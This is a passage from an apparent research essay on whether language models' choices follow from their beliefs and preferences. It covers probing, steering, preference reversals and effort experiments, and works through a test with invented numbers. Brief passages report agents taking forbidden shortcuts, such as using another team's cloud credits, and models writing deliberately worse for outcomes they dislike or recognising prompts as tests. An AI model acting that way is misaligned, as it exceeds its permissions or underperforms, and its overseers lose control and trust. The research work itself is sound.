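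The model's written reasoning influenced its move much more than the researchers' changes to its activations did. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the favoured move changed in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Steering the activations towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, no better than adding a random vector of the same size. However, this experiment steered towards moves rather than beliefs, so it doesn't show whether changing the model's beliefs would have changed its move.

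### From observation to belief and from belief to action

In a grid, the prompt shows everything the agent needs to know, but in many decisions the agent has to infer something hidden. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied such decisions in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a simplified form of poker, a word game with a hidden impostor, and repeated games in which two players each choose A or B. In the repeated games, the prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play, but the model had to infer how often its opponent would choose A.

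The link from observation to belief was weak. In four of five tasks, linear probes estimated hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked. But these decoded beliefs became less accurate when the models had to combine several inferences. They also responded less to new evidence as the repeated games went on. By the tenth round, the correlation between changes in the decoded beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule requires had fallen by more than half.

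Reports are sometimes more accurate than probes, though. Okcu and colleagues tested both on whether neighbouring cells were walls in 15 grid states. The reports were always right, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The walls were visible in the prompt, so the model could check them again when asked. A belief about what a policy would do is more like a belief about the opponent's hidden strategy, because the model has to infer both.

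To measure the link from belief to action, Sobotka and colleagues calculated which action would earn the most in the repeated games if the decoded belief were correct. Choosing that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure includes games where the gain would have been small, but the average loss was large. Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

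This decoded estimate may not be the model's belief. A linear predictor that saw only the payoffs and history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe, so the probe may have been counting the opponent's past choices itself. But the models also failed to make the best use of the estimates they reported when asked about the opponent's strategy, so the result doesn't rest on the probe alone. The researchers assumed that the models wanted as many points as possible, as stated in the prompt. A model that cared about something else, such as its opponent's score, could make the same choices coherently.

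Some of the loss came from Llama's preference for the letter A, not from its beliefs or values. Llama often gave action A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best choice, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference held even when the researchers listed B first, so swapping the order of the options without swapping their labels wouldn't remove it.

When the researchers steered the models towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, in around 70% of trials the models' play moved closer to what that belief would normally produce, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was about the same as chance. The researchers suggest that the models convert beliefs into actions poorly, perhaps because the choice depends on a broader representation and the probe finds only one part of it.

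Newer models do better in simple cases. GPT-5.4 mini's activations aren't public, so the researchers used its reported beliefs instead. Choosing the best action given those beliefs would have improved the expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Tests with only two actions may therefore miss failures that would appear with more.

Steering was more successful in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the researchers gave a model a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. To measure how strongly "Paris" and "New York" featured in the model's reasoning, they copied its activations into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe them, and checked which city it named. The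 false answer featured more strongly when the original prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post.

They then repeatedly added activations representing the rejected answer while the model reasoned. In Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, this shifted the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. These figures count any shift in that direction, even if the model still gave its original answer. Unrelated activations had no similar effect.

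Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. This definition is much looser than that of a causal belief. Strengthening "New York" makes the answer "New York" more likely, but it may only prime those words, without changing what the model believes about France. In a means-ends test, the belief and the choice have different content. To go from "the nets will reduce malaria" to "adopt the programme", the model also has to use the value of the end and the programme's costs. This may be one reason that steering beliefs about an opponent had less effect.

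These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A model may fail because it misjudges its situation, or it may represent the situation well and still choose badly. The measured share of each kind of failure depends on the task and on how well the probe works, so a tester can't assume that the share caused by mistaken beliefs in a grid task also applies to a model's views on malaria policy.

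### A probe for what an action would do

None of these four studies trained a probe to detect a model's beliefs about what an action would change. Okcu and colleagues decoded beliefs about the current state, then used the known rules of the grid to work out where each move would lead. A bed-net programme has no such rules. A model could have exactly the right beliefs about how common malaria is and how many households own nets, and still be wrong about what more nets would do.

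The same problem can arise in a grid. Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The model might have thought the key would help, or it might have had a habit of collecting keys regardless of their effect. A perfect map of the grid couldn't distinguish between these explanations, because it wouldn't include the model's belief about what the key does.

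A probe for the believed effect would need examples that share a situation but differ in the action, so that it learns the difference an action makes instead of how likely the end is anyway. The labels are harder to obtain, because a probe trained on the true effects of policies would learn to predict the truth and could miss the mistaken beliefs that matter most here. The tester could instead invent situations, state how each action works, and check that the model gives the right effect when asked. Some of the situations should resemble the drug example, in which patients who take the drug recover less often even though it helps them. The probe would then have to work on real policies whose effects the prompt doesn't state.

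The examples should also separate the effect from everything that usually accompanies it. If the model approves of most of the actions that work, the probe may learn to detect approval instead. Lu and colleagues found an overlap between approval and truth, so this is a real risk. The training set therefore needs unpleasant actions that work and pleasant ones that don't. It also needs cases with the same effect but different costs, so that the model accepts some actions and rejects others. Otherwise the probe could detect the choice the model is about to make.

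Steering can then test whether the model uses the decoded effect. If a programme costs 1 unit and steering raises its believed effect from 0.05 to 0.20, the change in the total should depend on the value of the end.

| Value of the end | Total at 0.05 | Total at 0.20 | What steering should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | +1 | turn most rejections into acceptances |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.6 | make acceptance slightly more common |
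| −10 | −1.5 | −3 | make acceptance rarer |

The last row is the most informative, because it concerns an outcome the model prefers to avoid. A vector that only made the model more favourable to the programme, or more likely to answer "A", would increase acceptance in every row. The tester should also check that steering leaves the model's preferences over the ends unchanged, and compare the vector's effects with those of random vectors of the same size.

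Some agents make predictions about their actions explicit. In the 2026 paper *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each candidate action, and the agent then estimates the value of the result. A tester could read these predictions without training a probe, but they come from a separate component, so they don't reveal what the agent itself believes its actions will do.

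## Other reasons for rejecting an action believed to work

Suppose a model estimates the effect of the net programme at 0.30, prefers malaria to be rarer, and usually chooses in line with its estimates, but still rejects the programme. Doubt about the nets can't explain this, but the rejection might still be coherent. Each of the other possible explanations needs its own control. The model may dislike the programme itself, or it may value the end less in this prompt than in the one that measured its preference. The mismatch may also come from asking about ends in one format and means in another. If the test asks the model to work for an outcome instead of choosing an action, its ranking of outcomes may not affect how hard it works.

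### Dislike of the action itself

A tester can measure the programme's direct value by offering the same programme with its effect on the end removed. For example, the tester could state in the prompt that every household in the district already sleeps under a new treated net, so another free net would change nothing. The tester should then ask for the model's two probabilities again, because the model may still believe that spare nets help.

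This control has two weaknesses. Making the programme useless also makes it wasteful, which may give the model a new reason to reject it. Choices also carry little information when a model nearly always makes the same one. In the logit model, a direct value of −4 gives an acceptance rate of 1.8%, so 20 samples will probably contain no acceptances, and the tester can't distinguish −4 from −6.

Varying the effect instead of removing it avoids both problems. Here are some invented results for districts where the model expects the nets to do more or less good:

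| Believed effect | Share of samples accepting | Total implied by the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 27% | −1 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 73% | +1 |

The total rises by 1 for every 0.10 of believed effect, so the end is worth 10 to the model. Extending the line to an effect of zero gives a direct value of −4, which makes the rejection at 0.30 coherent. If the model's total for a programme with no effect is −5, the extra −1 is probably dislike of waste. If acceptance doesn't rise with the believed effect, even though the model prefers malaria to be rarer, dislike alone doesn't explain the rejection. Either the model is ignoring its own estimate or it treats something about the programme as ruling it out.

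A tester can also keep the effect the same and change the action. If the model believes that indoor spraying would have the same effect as nets, the value of the end counts equally for both programmes, so its preference between them depends only on their direct values. A model that accepts spraying but rejects nets must object to something about the nets. If it rejects every programme with that effect, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as public spending, or a low value for the end. Dislike of a programme can lower the effect the model reports for it, so the tester should ask about effects before introducing any objectionable details and use those answers to match the programmes.

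Rules need separate treatment because a model may not weigh them against an action's benefits. If breaking a rule against free handouts has a direct value of −4, a large enough effect will outweigh it. A model that treats the rule as binding will refuse however well the nets work, and no finite direct value describes that. The tester can distinguish these cases by raising the effect while the rule is in force, then lifting the rule and asking again.

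*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied permission and usefulness separately. It gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall with another team's cloud credits. Use of the shortcut rose by 6.2 percentage points when the instructions permitted it instead of forbidding it. It fell from that level by 7.6 points when the shortcut was still permitted but no longer helped with the task. With 210 runs per condition, that works out to 4 uses when the shortcut was forbidden and useful, 17 when permitted and useful, and 1 when permitted and useless.

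The agents therefore rarely took the shortcut for its own sake. The low rate in the permitted and useful condition doesn't suggest incoherence either, because the official procedure was available there and almost always worked, so the shortcut added little. The agents could also inspect the files and try the tools, which gave them better grounds for believing the scenario than a short prompt would. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed how useful the shortcut was without asking the agents how useful they thought it was. An agent that hadn't noticed the change would look like one that took shortcuts for their own sake. A means-ends test with the same design should also ask the model what effect it expects the action to have in each condition.

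### An unstable preference for the end

A model may value the end differently in the prompt that measures its value and the prompt that offers the means. If the programme costs 1 and has a believed effect of 0.30, it is worth accepting only if the end is worth more than 1 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3. A model might value rarer malaria at 10 when comparing health outcomes and at 3 when reading about a ministry's budget. A tester who had measured the value as 10 would expect the model to accept the programme, but rejecting it is coherent if the model values the end at 3 when it makes the choice.

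In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences over outcomes stay in order when the comparison changes. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 of these seven-step "value ladders". One ladder runs from ten minutes of a faint flicker of contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person has ever felt.

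The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The models then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers a higher step should choose it over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a lower one. Only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a base model, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

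*Incoherent Values?*, an online summary from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, includes an example in which the fixed alternative was saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 chose happiness over the alligator less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the top step than at the one below it.

Mistaken beliefs about the world probably don't explain such reversals. A model might have odd ideas about happiness or alligators, but if those ideas stay the same, they can't make it prefer a higher step in a direct comparison and a lower step against the alligator. The models also had no task to perform, so it doesn't matter whether they thought their effort would affect anything.

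Random variation could explain some of the reversals. Suppose a model's true rates of choosing two neighbouring steps are 50% and 55%. With 20 independent samples of each, the observed rates will be in the wrong order nearly a third of the time, and a single reversal makes the whole sequence fail. The researchers reduced this problem by using the models' least random setting, and report that most choice rates were close to 0 or 1. They acknowledge that a model may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

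The strict score can also be too lenient, because it passes flat sequences. If a model always answers "A", swapping the order of the options makes it choose every step exactly half the time, which earns a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but it often made the same choice whatever the quality of the outcome. Its choice rates changed little from one step to the next, and a statistical test found a significant upward trend in only 58.0% of its sequences with reasoning, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning kept only 25.3% of sequences in order, but 86.1% had a significant trend, so it did respond to the quality of the outcome, though not consistently from step to step.

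Reasoning raised the strict score of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, but it also reduced the share of their sequences with a significant trend. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choices that no longer respond to small differences in quality. GLM-4.5's strict score instead fell with reasoning, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Someone running a means-ends test can choose a few increasing amounts of the end, such as 10%, 20% and 40% fewer malaria cases, and compare each with several fixed alternatives. Exact quantities may be easier for a model to keep in order than degrees of happiness. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved, although fitting a single scale to thousands of choices also smooths out local reversals.

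The tester should also measure again how much the model values the end, in the same setting as the programme. If all the measured values are above the break-even value of 3.3, instability doesn't explain the rejection. If some are above it and some below, the model's preference for the end is unstable, and the tester can't tell whether the model also failed to connect that end to the means.

### Choosing one option and pricing another higher

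A model may have stable preferences within each type of question but rank the same options differently when the type of question changes. Psychologists have found these "preference reversals" in people. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), Lichtenstein and Slovic began this research in 1971, and Grether and Plott later made it well known among economists.

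One gamble offers an 80% chance of $10, and another offers a 25% chance of $32. Each pays $8 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price for the riskier one. Someone who prefers the safer gamble should value it at least as highly in money, so the two answers conflict.

In a preregistered 2026 experiment, a researcher put such questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For each of 28 pairs of gambles, the researcher asked the model in separate prompts to choose a gamble, to set a selling price for the safer one, and to set a selling price for the riskier one. The researcher repeated each question 10 times at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

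Let c be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble, and let v be the chance that a randomly drawn price for the safer gamble is higher than one for the riskier gamble, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time and independently prices it higher 35% of the time, its choices and prices disagree at an expected rate of 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59.

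| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Smallest inconsistency the shares allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The total is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that chose and priced at random would score 50%. The bottom row, the difference between c and v, is more informative because no way of pairing the answers can remove it. With only 10 samples per question, sampling error alone could make this difference average as much as 16%, but the observed figures are well above that. Most of the inconsistency is also in the direction usually found in people, whereas random answers would favour neither direction.

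The prompts stated the probabilities, so ignorance of the odds can't explain the reversals. Even if a model doubted the stated odds, the same doubts should have affected both its choices and its prices. Disbelief in the scenario can't explain the reversals either, because the gambles were equally hypothetical in both kinds of prompt. The models also rarely made the error when one gamble was better in every respect, so they could compare gambles in general.

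One possible explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probability of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize. A model may also have learned the pattern from published examples, or interpreted a selling price as an opening offer in a negotiation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) found that people's answers were highly regular within choice tasks and within valuation tasks, and that intransitive choices weren't the main cause of the reversals. Checking a model's choices for cycles might therefore miss the reversals.

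Smaller format changes seem to do less harm. *PriceBench* (2026) examines how models weigh price, quality and brand when making bookings. Changing the layout, listing the price first, adding a mild client persona, or asking for reasoning before the answer affected the strength of six models' preferences but not their direction. In every version, though, the models still chose between options.

A difference in sharpness can still cause errors if the tester combines numbers from different formats. Suppose the nets' contribution to the end is worth 3 units and their drawbacks are worth −2, for a total of +1. If the tester measures the drawbacks in a format that doubles every utility, they appear to be worth −4 and the total becomes −1. And if the tester measures the value of making malaria rarer by asking for a budget, but presents the programme as a choice, a mismatch may be another preference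 reversal. The tester should use the same format for ends, means and side effects, then repeat the whole test in a different format. An inconsistency that appears in only one format isn't good evidence of a general failure to connect means to ends.

### Preferences that affect advice but not effort

Some studies make the model's own work the means to an end. Researchers tell the model that an outcome will follow if it does a task well, then check whether it does better work for outcomes it prefers. Unlike a choice between two described programmes, this tests whether a preference motivates the model.

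*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested both advice and effort. Five unnamed frontier models compared 72 entities that a user might donate money to. Separately, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked each model which of two entities to give it to. The ranking from each model's advice closely matched its ranking from the first comparison, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved entities they ranked low.

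The results for effort were much weaker. In one experiment, a user said that answering a yes-or-no question correctly would win $1,000 for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. Both positive effects were tiny; one model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on two sets of longer tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten entities per model there and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

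Beliefs about causes and effects may explain much of this difference. Giving advice takes a model almost no effort, so if it thinks there is any chance that the user will listen, it has a reason to name the entity it prefers. It has a reason to work harder only if it thinks extra work will change the result. The yes-or-no prompts required an immediate one-word answer, and the researchers had minimised the models' reasoning, so the models had little opportunity to try harder. The researchers didn't ask the models whether trying harder would make a correct answer more likely.

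The advice result is also a weaker test than it appears. The question used to measure preference was which entity had "the most positive impact on the world", which is a question about effects. A model could answer both that question and the request for advice from one opinion about which entity does more good. That would sensibly connect a belief to a recommendation, but the design doesn't separately measure how much the model values the good each entity does. It also leaves out the effect of an additional $1,000. A large organisation might do more good overall but have less use for the money than a small one.

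*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a more direct test of effort. The researchers ranked outcomes for each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using the method from Mazeika and colleagues. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's text was judged the best, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models compared the text written for a top-third outcome with the text written for a bottom-third outcome, without seeing the outcomes. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie and were left out of the win rates.

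| What differed between the prompts | Side counted as winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort, or none | instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome mentioned | harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the win rate of preferred outcomes, 48.7% to 53.6%, includes chance. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably increase the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models could have done better, since telling them to try harder improved their work.

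The researchers conclude that a coherent ranking doesn't imply that the outcomes act as incentives. But they didn't ask the models to estimate their chances of winning, or how much extra care would help. A model might expect strong competitors, or think that its usual essay was about as good as it could write.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose the preferred outcome is worth 2 units more than the other, close to the study's average gap of 2.18. Suppose also that the model tries hard half the time for the less preferred outcome, that the logit formula gives its probability of trying hard, and that trying hard improves its writing as much as the instruction did.

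| How much trying hard is believed to raise the chance of winning | How often the model tries hard for the preferred outcome | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 52.5% | 50.7% |
| 30 points | 64.6% | 53.9% |
| 100 points | 88.1% | 60.2% |

On these assumptions, the study could detect motivation only in models that believed effort would raise their chance of winning by about 30 percentage points or more. A model that believed effort would add only 5 points would look unmotivated even if it connected means to ends correctly.

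The belief explanation fits less well with the study's finding that prompts with highly valued outcomes, including saving 1,000 lives, produced no better writing than prompts that mentioned no outcome. If extra care has no downside for a model, even a 5-point effect should be enough reason to take it when lives are at stake. To keep the belief explanation, we would have to assume that effort has some downside for the model or that its decisions about effort are noisy.

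Other evidence suggests that negative incentives influence models more than positive ones do. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and performance, while encouraging prompts had mixed effects that depended on the model. It also found that models' reports of their motivation matched their choices of task, which a reader cited against the claim that preferences don't motivate. The researchers who ran the writing contests replied that they had held the task constant and varied only the outcome, and that a model reporting how much it likes a task may be predicting how well it will do.

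### Whether the model believed the scenario

A model may also doubt that any sponsor exists. This doubt is another causal belief, so the formula already covers it. If a model thinks there is a 50% chance that the contest is real, and that extra care would raise its chance of winning a real contest by 20 points, then it believes extra care would raise its chance of the outcome by only 10 points.

Disbelief should matter less when a model only chooses between described actions. If it gives the net programme a 50% chance of being real, the benefit of 3 and the loss of 1 both halve, so the total falls from +2 to +1 and accepting is still better. Effort is different because the model has to do the work whether or not the sponsor is real. Disbelief could still distort a choice between programmes if it leads the model to give the answer it thinks a researcher wants.

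A reader suggested that the models could tell the writing contests were fake. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes, such as funding for bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, made the writing worse when presented in the same kind of prompt. They added that two other language models read the models' written reasoning and judged that it rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the scenario at face value.

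The results for harmful outcomes show that the models noticed what the sponsor would fund, but not that they believed the sponsor was real. A model trained to avoid assisting with weapons may write less helpfully even in a scenario it considers fictional. This comparison also differs from the main one because the alternative was a prompt with no outcome rather than one with a less harmful outcome.

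A model's beliefs about winning could produce the same asymmetry. If it thinks its usual essay has a 90% chance of winning, extra care can add at most 10 percentage points, but a deliberately bad essay could take away nearly all 90. Such a model would have much more reason to write badly for a harmful outcome than to take extra care for a good one. This fits the researchers' account of the comparisons with the largest utility gaps, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, apparently because models wrote worse for policies they disliked rather than better for policies they liked.

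Slama and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may have recognised the prompts as research, but the researchers don't know how this would affect the results. A model's written reasoning can show that it recognised a prompt as research, but a model may also recognise one without writing this down.

A tester can address these doubts by asking each model, in a separate prompt, how likely the sponsor is to fund the outcome if the model takes extra care and how likely if it writes as usual. The difference between the answers includes any doubt about the contest itself. The tester can also strengthen the link between effort and outcome, for example by having the sponsor buy one bed net for every point the judges award, so that the model doesn't have to beat anyone for its effort to count. If the researcher really will buy the nets, the model would have an honest reason to believe the offer.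 If the model then reports that extra care would make a large difference, writes better when told to, and still doesn't write better for outcomes it prefers, neither disbelief nor pessimism about winning can explain the result.

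## A complete test worked through with numbers

The example below combines the checks and controls described so far into one test of a single language model. The test covers 100 actions, each of which serves an end the model prefers. All the data are invented.

### The order of the steps

1. Choose ends for which the model's preference is stable.
2. Write several actions for each end, ranging from ones the model probably considers useless to ones it probably considers very effective. Name the alternative to each action.
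3. In separate contexts, measure the value of each end, ask for the probability of the end with the action and with the alternative, and have the model choose between the two.
4. Measure each action's direct value, using a version of the action that has no effect on the end.
5. Predict each choice from these measurements, using a rule fixed before looking at the choices.
6. Compare the predictions with the choices.
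7. Repeat the measurements to find out how many of the mismatches could be noise.
8. Give the model evidence that changes its beliefs about some of the actions, and see whether its choices follow.

The contexts are separate because asking for a belief can affect the choice. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) discusses this problem in experiments that pay people for reporting their beliefs accurately.

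The range of believed effects in step 2 matters because a coherent model would accept every action if it believed they were all effective and had little downside. The tester couldn't then distinguish it from a model that accepts all actions regardless of its beliefs about them.

In the example, the tester writes five actions for each of 20 ends. For each action, the model answers each of the two belief questions five times, makes the real choice 20 times and makes the no-effect choice 20 times, with the options swapped in half of the choices. This takes 50 prompts per action, or 5,000 for all 100 actions, plus the prompts that measure the ends.

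### Choosing the ends

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare pairs of items in four tasks, such as choosing the funnier joke or the larger city. They used four wordings of the question and showed the items in each pair in both orders. In nearly every combination of model and task, independent noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

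A model that switches between rankings could produce false failures in a means-ends test. Suppose it uses one ranking in 70% of its answers and the opposite ranking in the other 30%. It might choose the outcome where malaria is rarer when asked about ends, then reject the bed-net programme in an answer that uses the opposite ranking. Each ranking could be consistent with the means chosen under it, but the tester can't tell which ranking produced which answer.

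The tester therefore keeps only ends that the model picks in at least 95% of samples, across four wordings and both orders. Fixing this rule in advance stops the tester from dropping ends because they give awkward results. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences between films, similarly required, before the analysis, that a model be at least 95% consistent on average when a comparison was repeated ten times. The researchers also included a wording about which film would suit an audience, which they expected to change the ranking. Including such a wording helps to show that the method can detect a real difference.

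In the example, 20 of 32 candidate ends pass. The results therefore don't apply to the model's less settled preferences.

### Putting ends and actions on one scale

If a model always picks an end, the tester learns that it prefers the end but not by how much, and so has no value to multiply by the believed effect. The tester can instead measure the preference in smaller steps. If the model picks a 5% fall in malaria over no change 73% of the time, the gap in value between them is 1 unit in the logit model. The tester then compares successive amounts in the same way and adds up the gaps to get the value of the whole end.

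The value of the end and the action's drawbacks also have to be in the same unit, because the break-even point is a ratio:

break-even effect = cost of the drawbacks ÷ value of the end

Doubling the numbers preserves the ratio only if both are doubled. The tester should therefore put the ends, the smaller steps and the no-effect actions into one set of forced choices with the same wording, and fit all the utilities together. The zero point of the scale doesn't matter because the test uses only differences.

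As a check, the tester can ask the model to choose between avoiding the drawbacks and a stated increase in the probability of the end. If the model is indifferent when the increase is 20 percentage points, the break-even effect is 0.20. But Yamin and colleagues found that stating probabilities can change the preferences a model's choices imply, so this check shouldn't be the main measurement.

### The invented results

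Here are four of the 100 actions, all for an end worth 10 units:

| Action | Believed effect | Direct value | Total | Prediction | Samples accepting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.30 | −1 | +2.0 | accept | 18 of 20 | coherent acceptance |
| Indoor spraying | 0.25 | −4 | −1.5 | reject | 3 of 20 | coherent rejection |
| Leaflets | 0.05 | −1 | −0.5 | reject | 15 of 20 | unjustified acceptance |
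| Draining ponds | 0.35 | −2 | +1.5 | accept | 4 of 20 | unexplained rejection |

The tester records whichever option the model chose in most of the samples. The results for all 100 actions are:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own beliefs and values justify the action | 61 | 12 | 73 |
| Its own beliefs and values don't justify the action | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

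Counting all 30 rejections as failures gives an apparent inconsistency rate of 30%. In 18 of them, the model's believed effect is too small to justify the action, which leaves 12 unexplained rejections. The model also accepts 9 actions that it should have rejected given its own beliefs. The residual rate is therefore (12 + 9) ÷ 100 = 21%.

A residual rate of 21% isn't impressive by itself, since a model that accepted every action would have a rate of 27%. This model accepts 84% of the actions its beliefs justify and only 33% of the others, which is stronger evidence that it uses those beliefs. It accepts about 70% of the actions overall, and if it chose them at random, we'd expect a residual rate of 41%.

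### Retest noise and uncertainty

Repeating exactly the same prompt can make a model look more stable than it is. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the model Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons, but swapping the order of the options changed the winner in almost 9% of cases. The repeats also have to be independent. Yamin and colleagues gave each sample its own random seed because their software would otherwise have returned identical text for identical prompts, which would have made a noisy model look perfectly consistent.

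In the example, the tester reruns the test with new wordings. Of the 21 original mismatches, 15 recur and 6 disappear, and 5 new ones appear. The overall rate barely changes, from 21% to 20%, even though more than a quarter of the original mismatches were unstable. The 15 that recurred are the better starting point for studying individual failures.

The result is also uncertain because the tester used only 100 actions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in simulations. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for percentages. The Wilson interval for 21 mismatches in 100 actions is 14% to 30%. If the tester had found no mismatches, the usual interval would have had zero width, while the Wilson interval would have been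 0% to 3.7%.

Sampling each choice 20 times makes the result for that action more reliable, but the sample size is still 100 actions, not 2,000. The actions also aren't fully independent, because each end has five of them. If results for actions with the same end have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 actions provide about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the interval widens to 12–33%. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian models for grouped questions like these, because the standard adjustment is also unreliable in small samples.

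The 9-point drop from the apparent rate to the residual rate is uncertain too. It depends on the 27 actions that the model's beliefs don't justify, of which it rejects 18 and accepts 9. Even if we treat the actions as independent, an approximate 95% interval for the drop is −1 to 19 points. So the tester can't be confident that accounting for beliefs would lower the rate in a new set of actions, even though it changed the result for 27 actions in this test.

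### Why noisy beliefs seem to matter less

Random error in the reported beliefs makes a model's choices look less responsive to those beliefs than they are. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes the same problem in studies of diet. A week's food diary is a noisy measure of someone's usual diet, and the noise makes a link between diet and disease look weaker than it is.

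For an end worth 10 units, a coherent model's log odds of accepting an action should rise by 1 for every 10 percentage points of believed effect. Suppose the tester uses one pair of belief answers per action and finds a rise of only 0.60 for the same increase. The model then seems to give its beliefs 60% of the weight it should.

To correct this, the tester needs to know the *reliability* of the measurements, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between actions:

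reliability = variance of true beliefs ÷ (variance of true beliefs + variance of error)

In the example, the true believed effects have a standard deviation of 15 points across actions, and single answers have a random error of 8 points. A believed effect is the difference between two answers, so its error variance is 2 × 8² = 128. Its reliability is 225 ÷ (225 + 128) = 0.64. Dividing the observed slope of 0.60 by this reliability gives 0.94, so beliefs have nearly their full weight in the model's choices. This correction is exact for a linear relationship and approximate for yes-or-no choices.

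The tester can't observe the true beliefs but can estimate the reliability by asking twice. If one action's believed effect is 10 points higher than another's in the first set of answers, it should be about 6.4 points higher on average in the second. Averaging five pairs of answers raises the reliability to 0.90, so the result depends much less on the correction.

Reliability has to be measured for each model and type of question. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions as if they were particular people, ten times per person. Reliability was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash on another. Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 would increase a slope by two-thirds, while correcting for 0.98 would barely change it.

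Researchers can also use answers to related questions instead of exact repeats. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) used this method in an experiment on people's predictions about AI choices. Every corrected estimate was larger than its uncorrected counterpart.

Noise can also make other factors look more influential than they are. Suppose a model tends to believe that pleasant-sounding actions work. If the tester measures its beliefs badly, some of the beliefs' influence will appear to come from how pleasant the actions sound. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) warn about such imperfect controls in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, and found that correcting for measurement error substantially changed the results of three classic experiments.

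The correction assumes that the errors are random and independent. Keogh and White suggest trying different values for errors that repetition can't reveal. If the errors in repeated answers have a correlation of ρ, and reports rise by θ points for each point of true belief, the slope should be divided by

(estimated reliability − ρ) ÷ [θ × (1 − ρ)]

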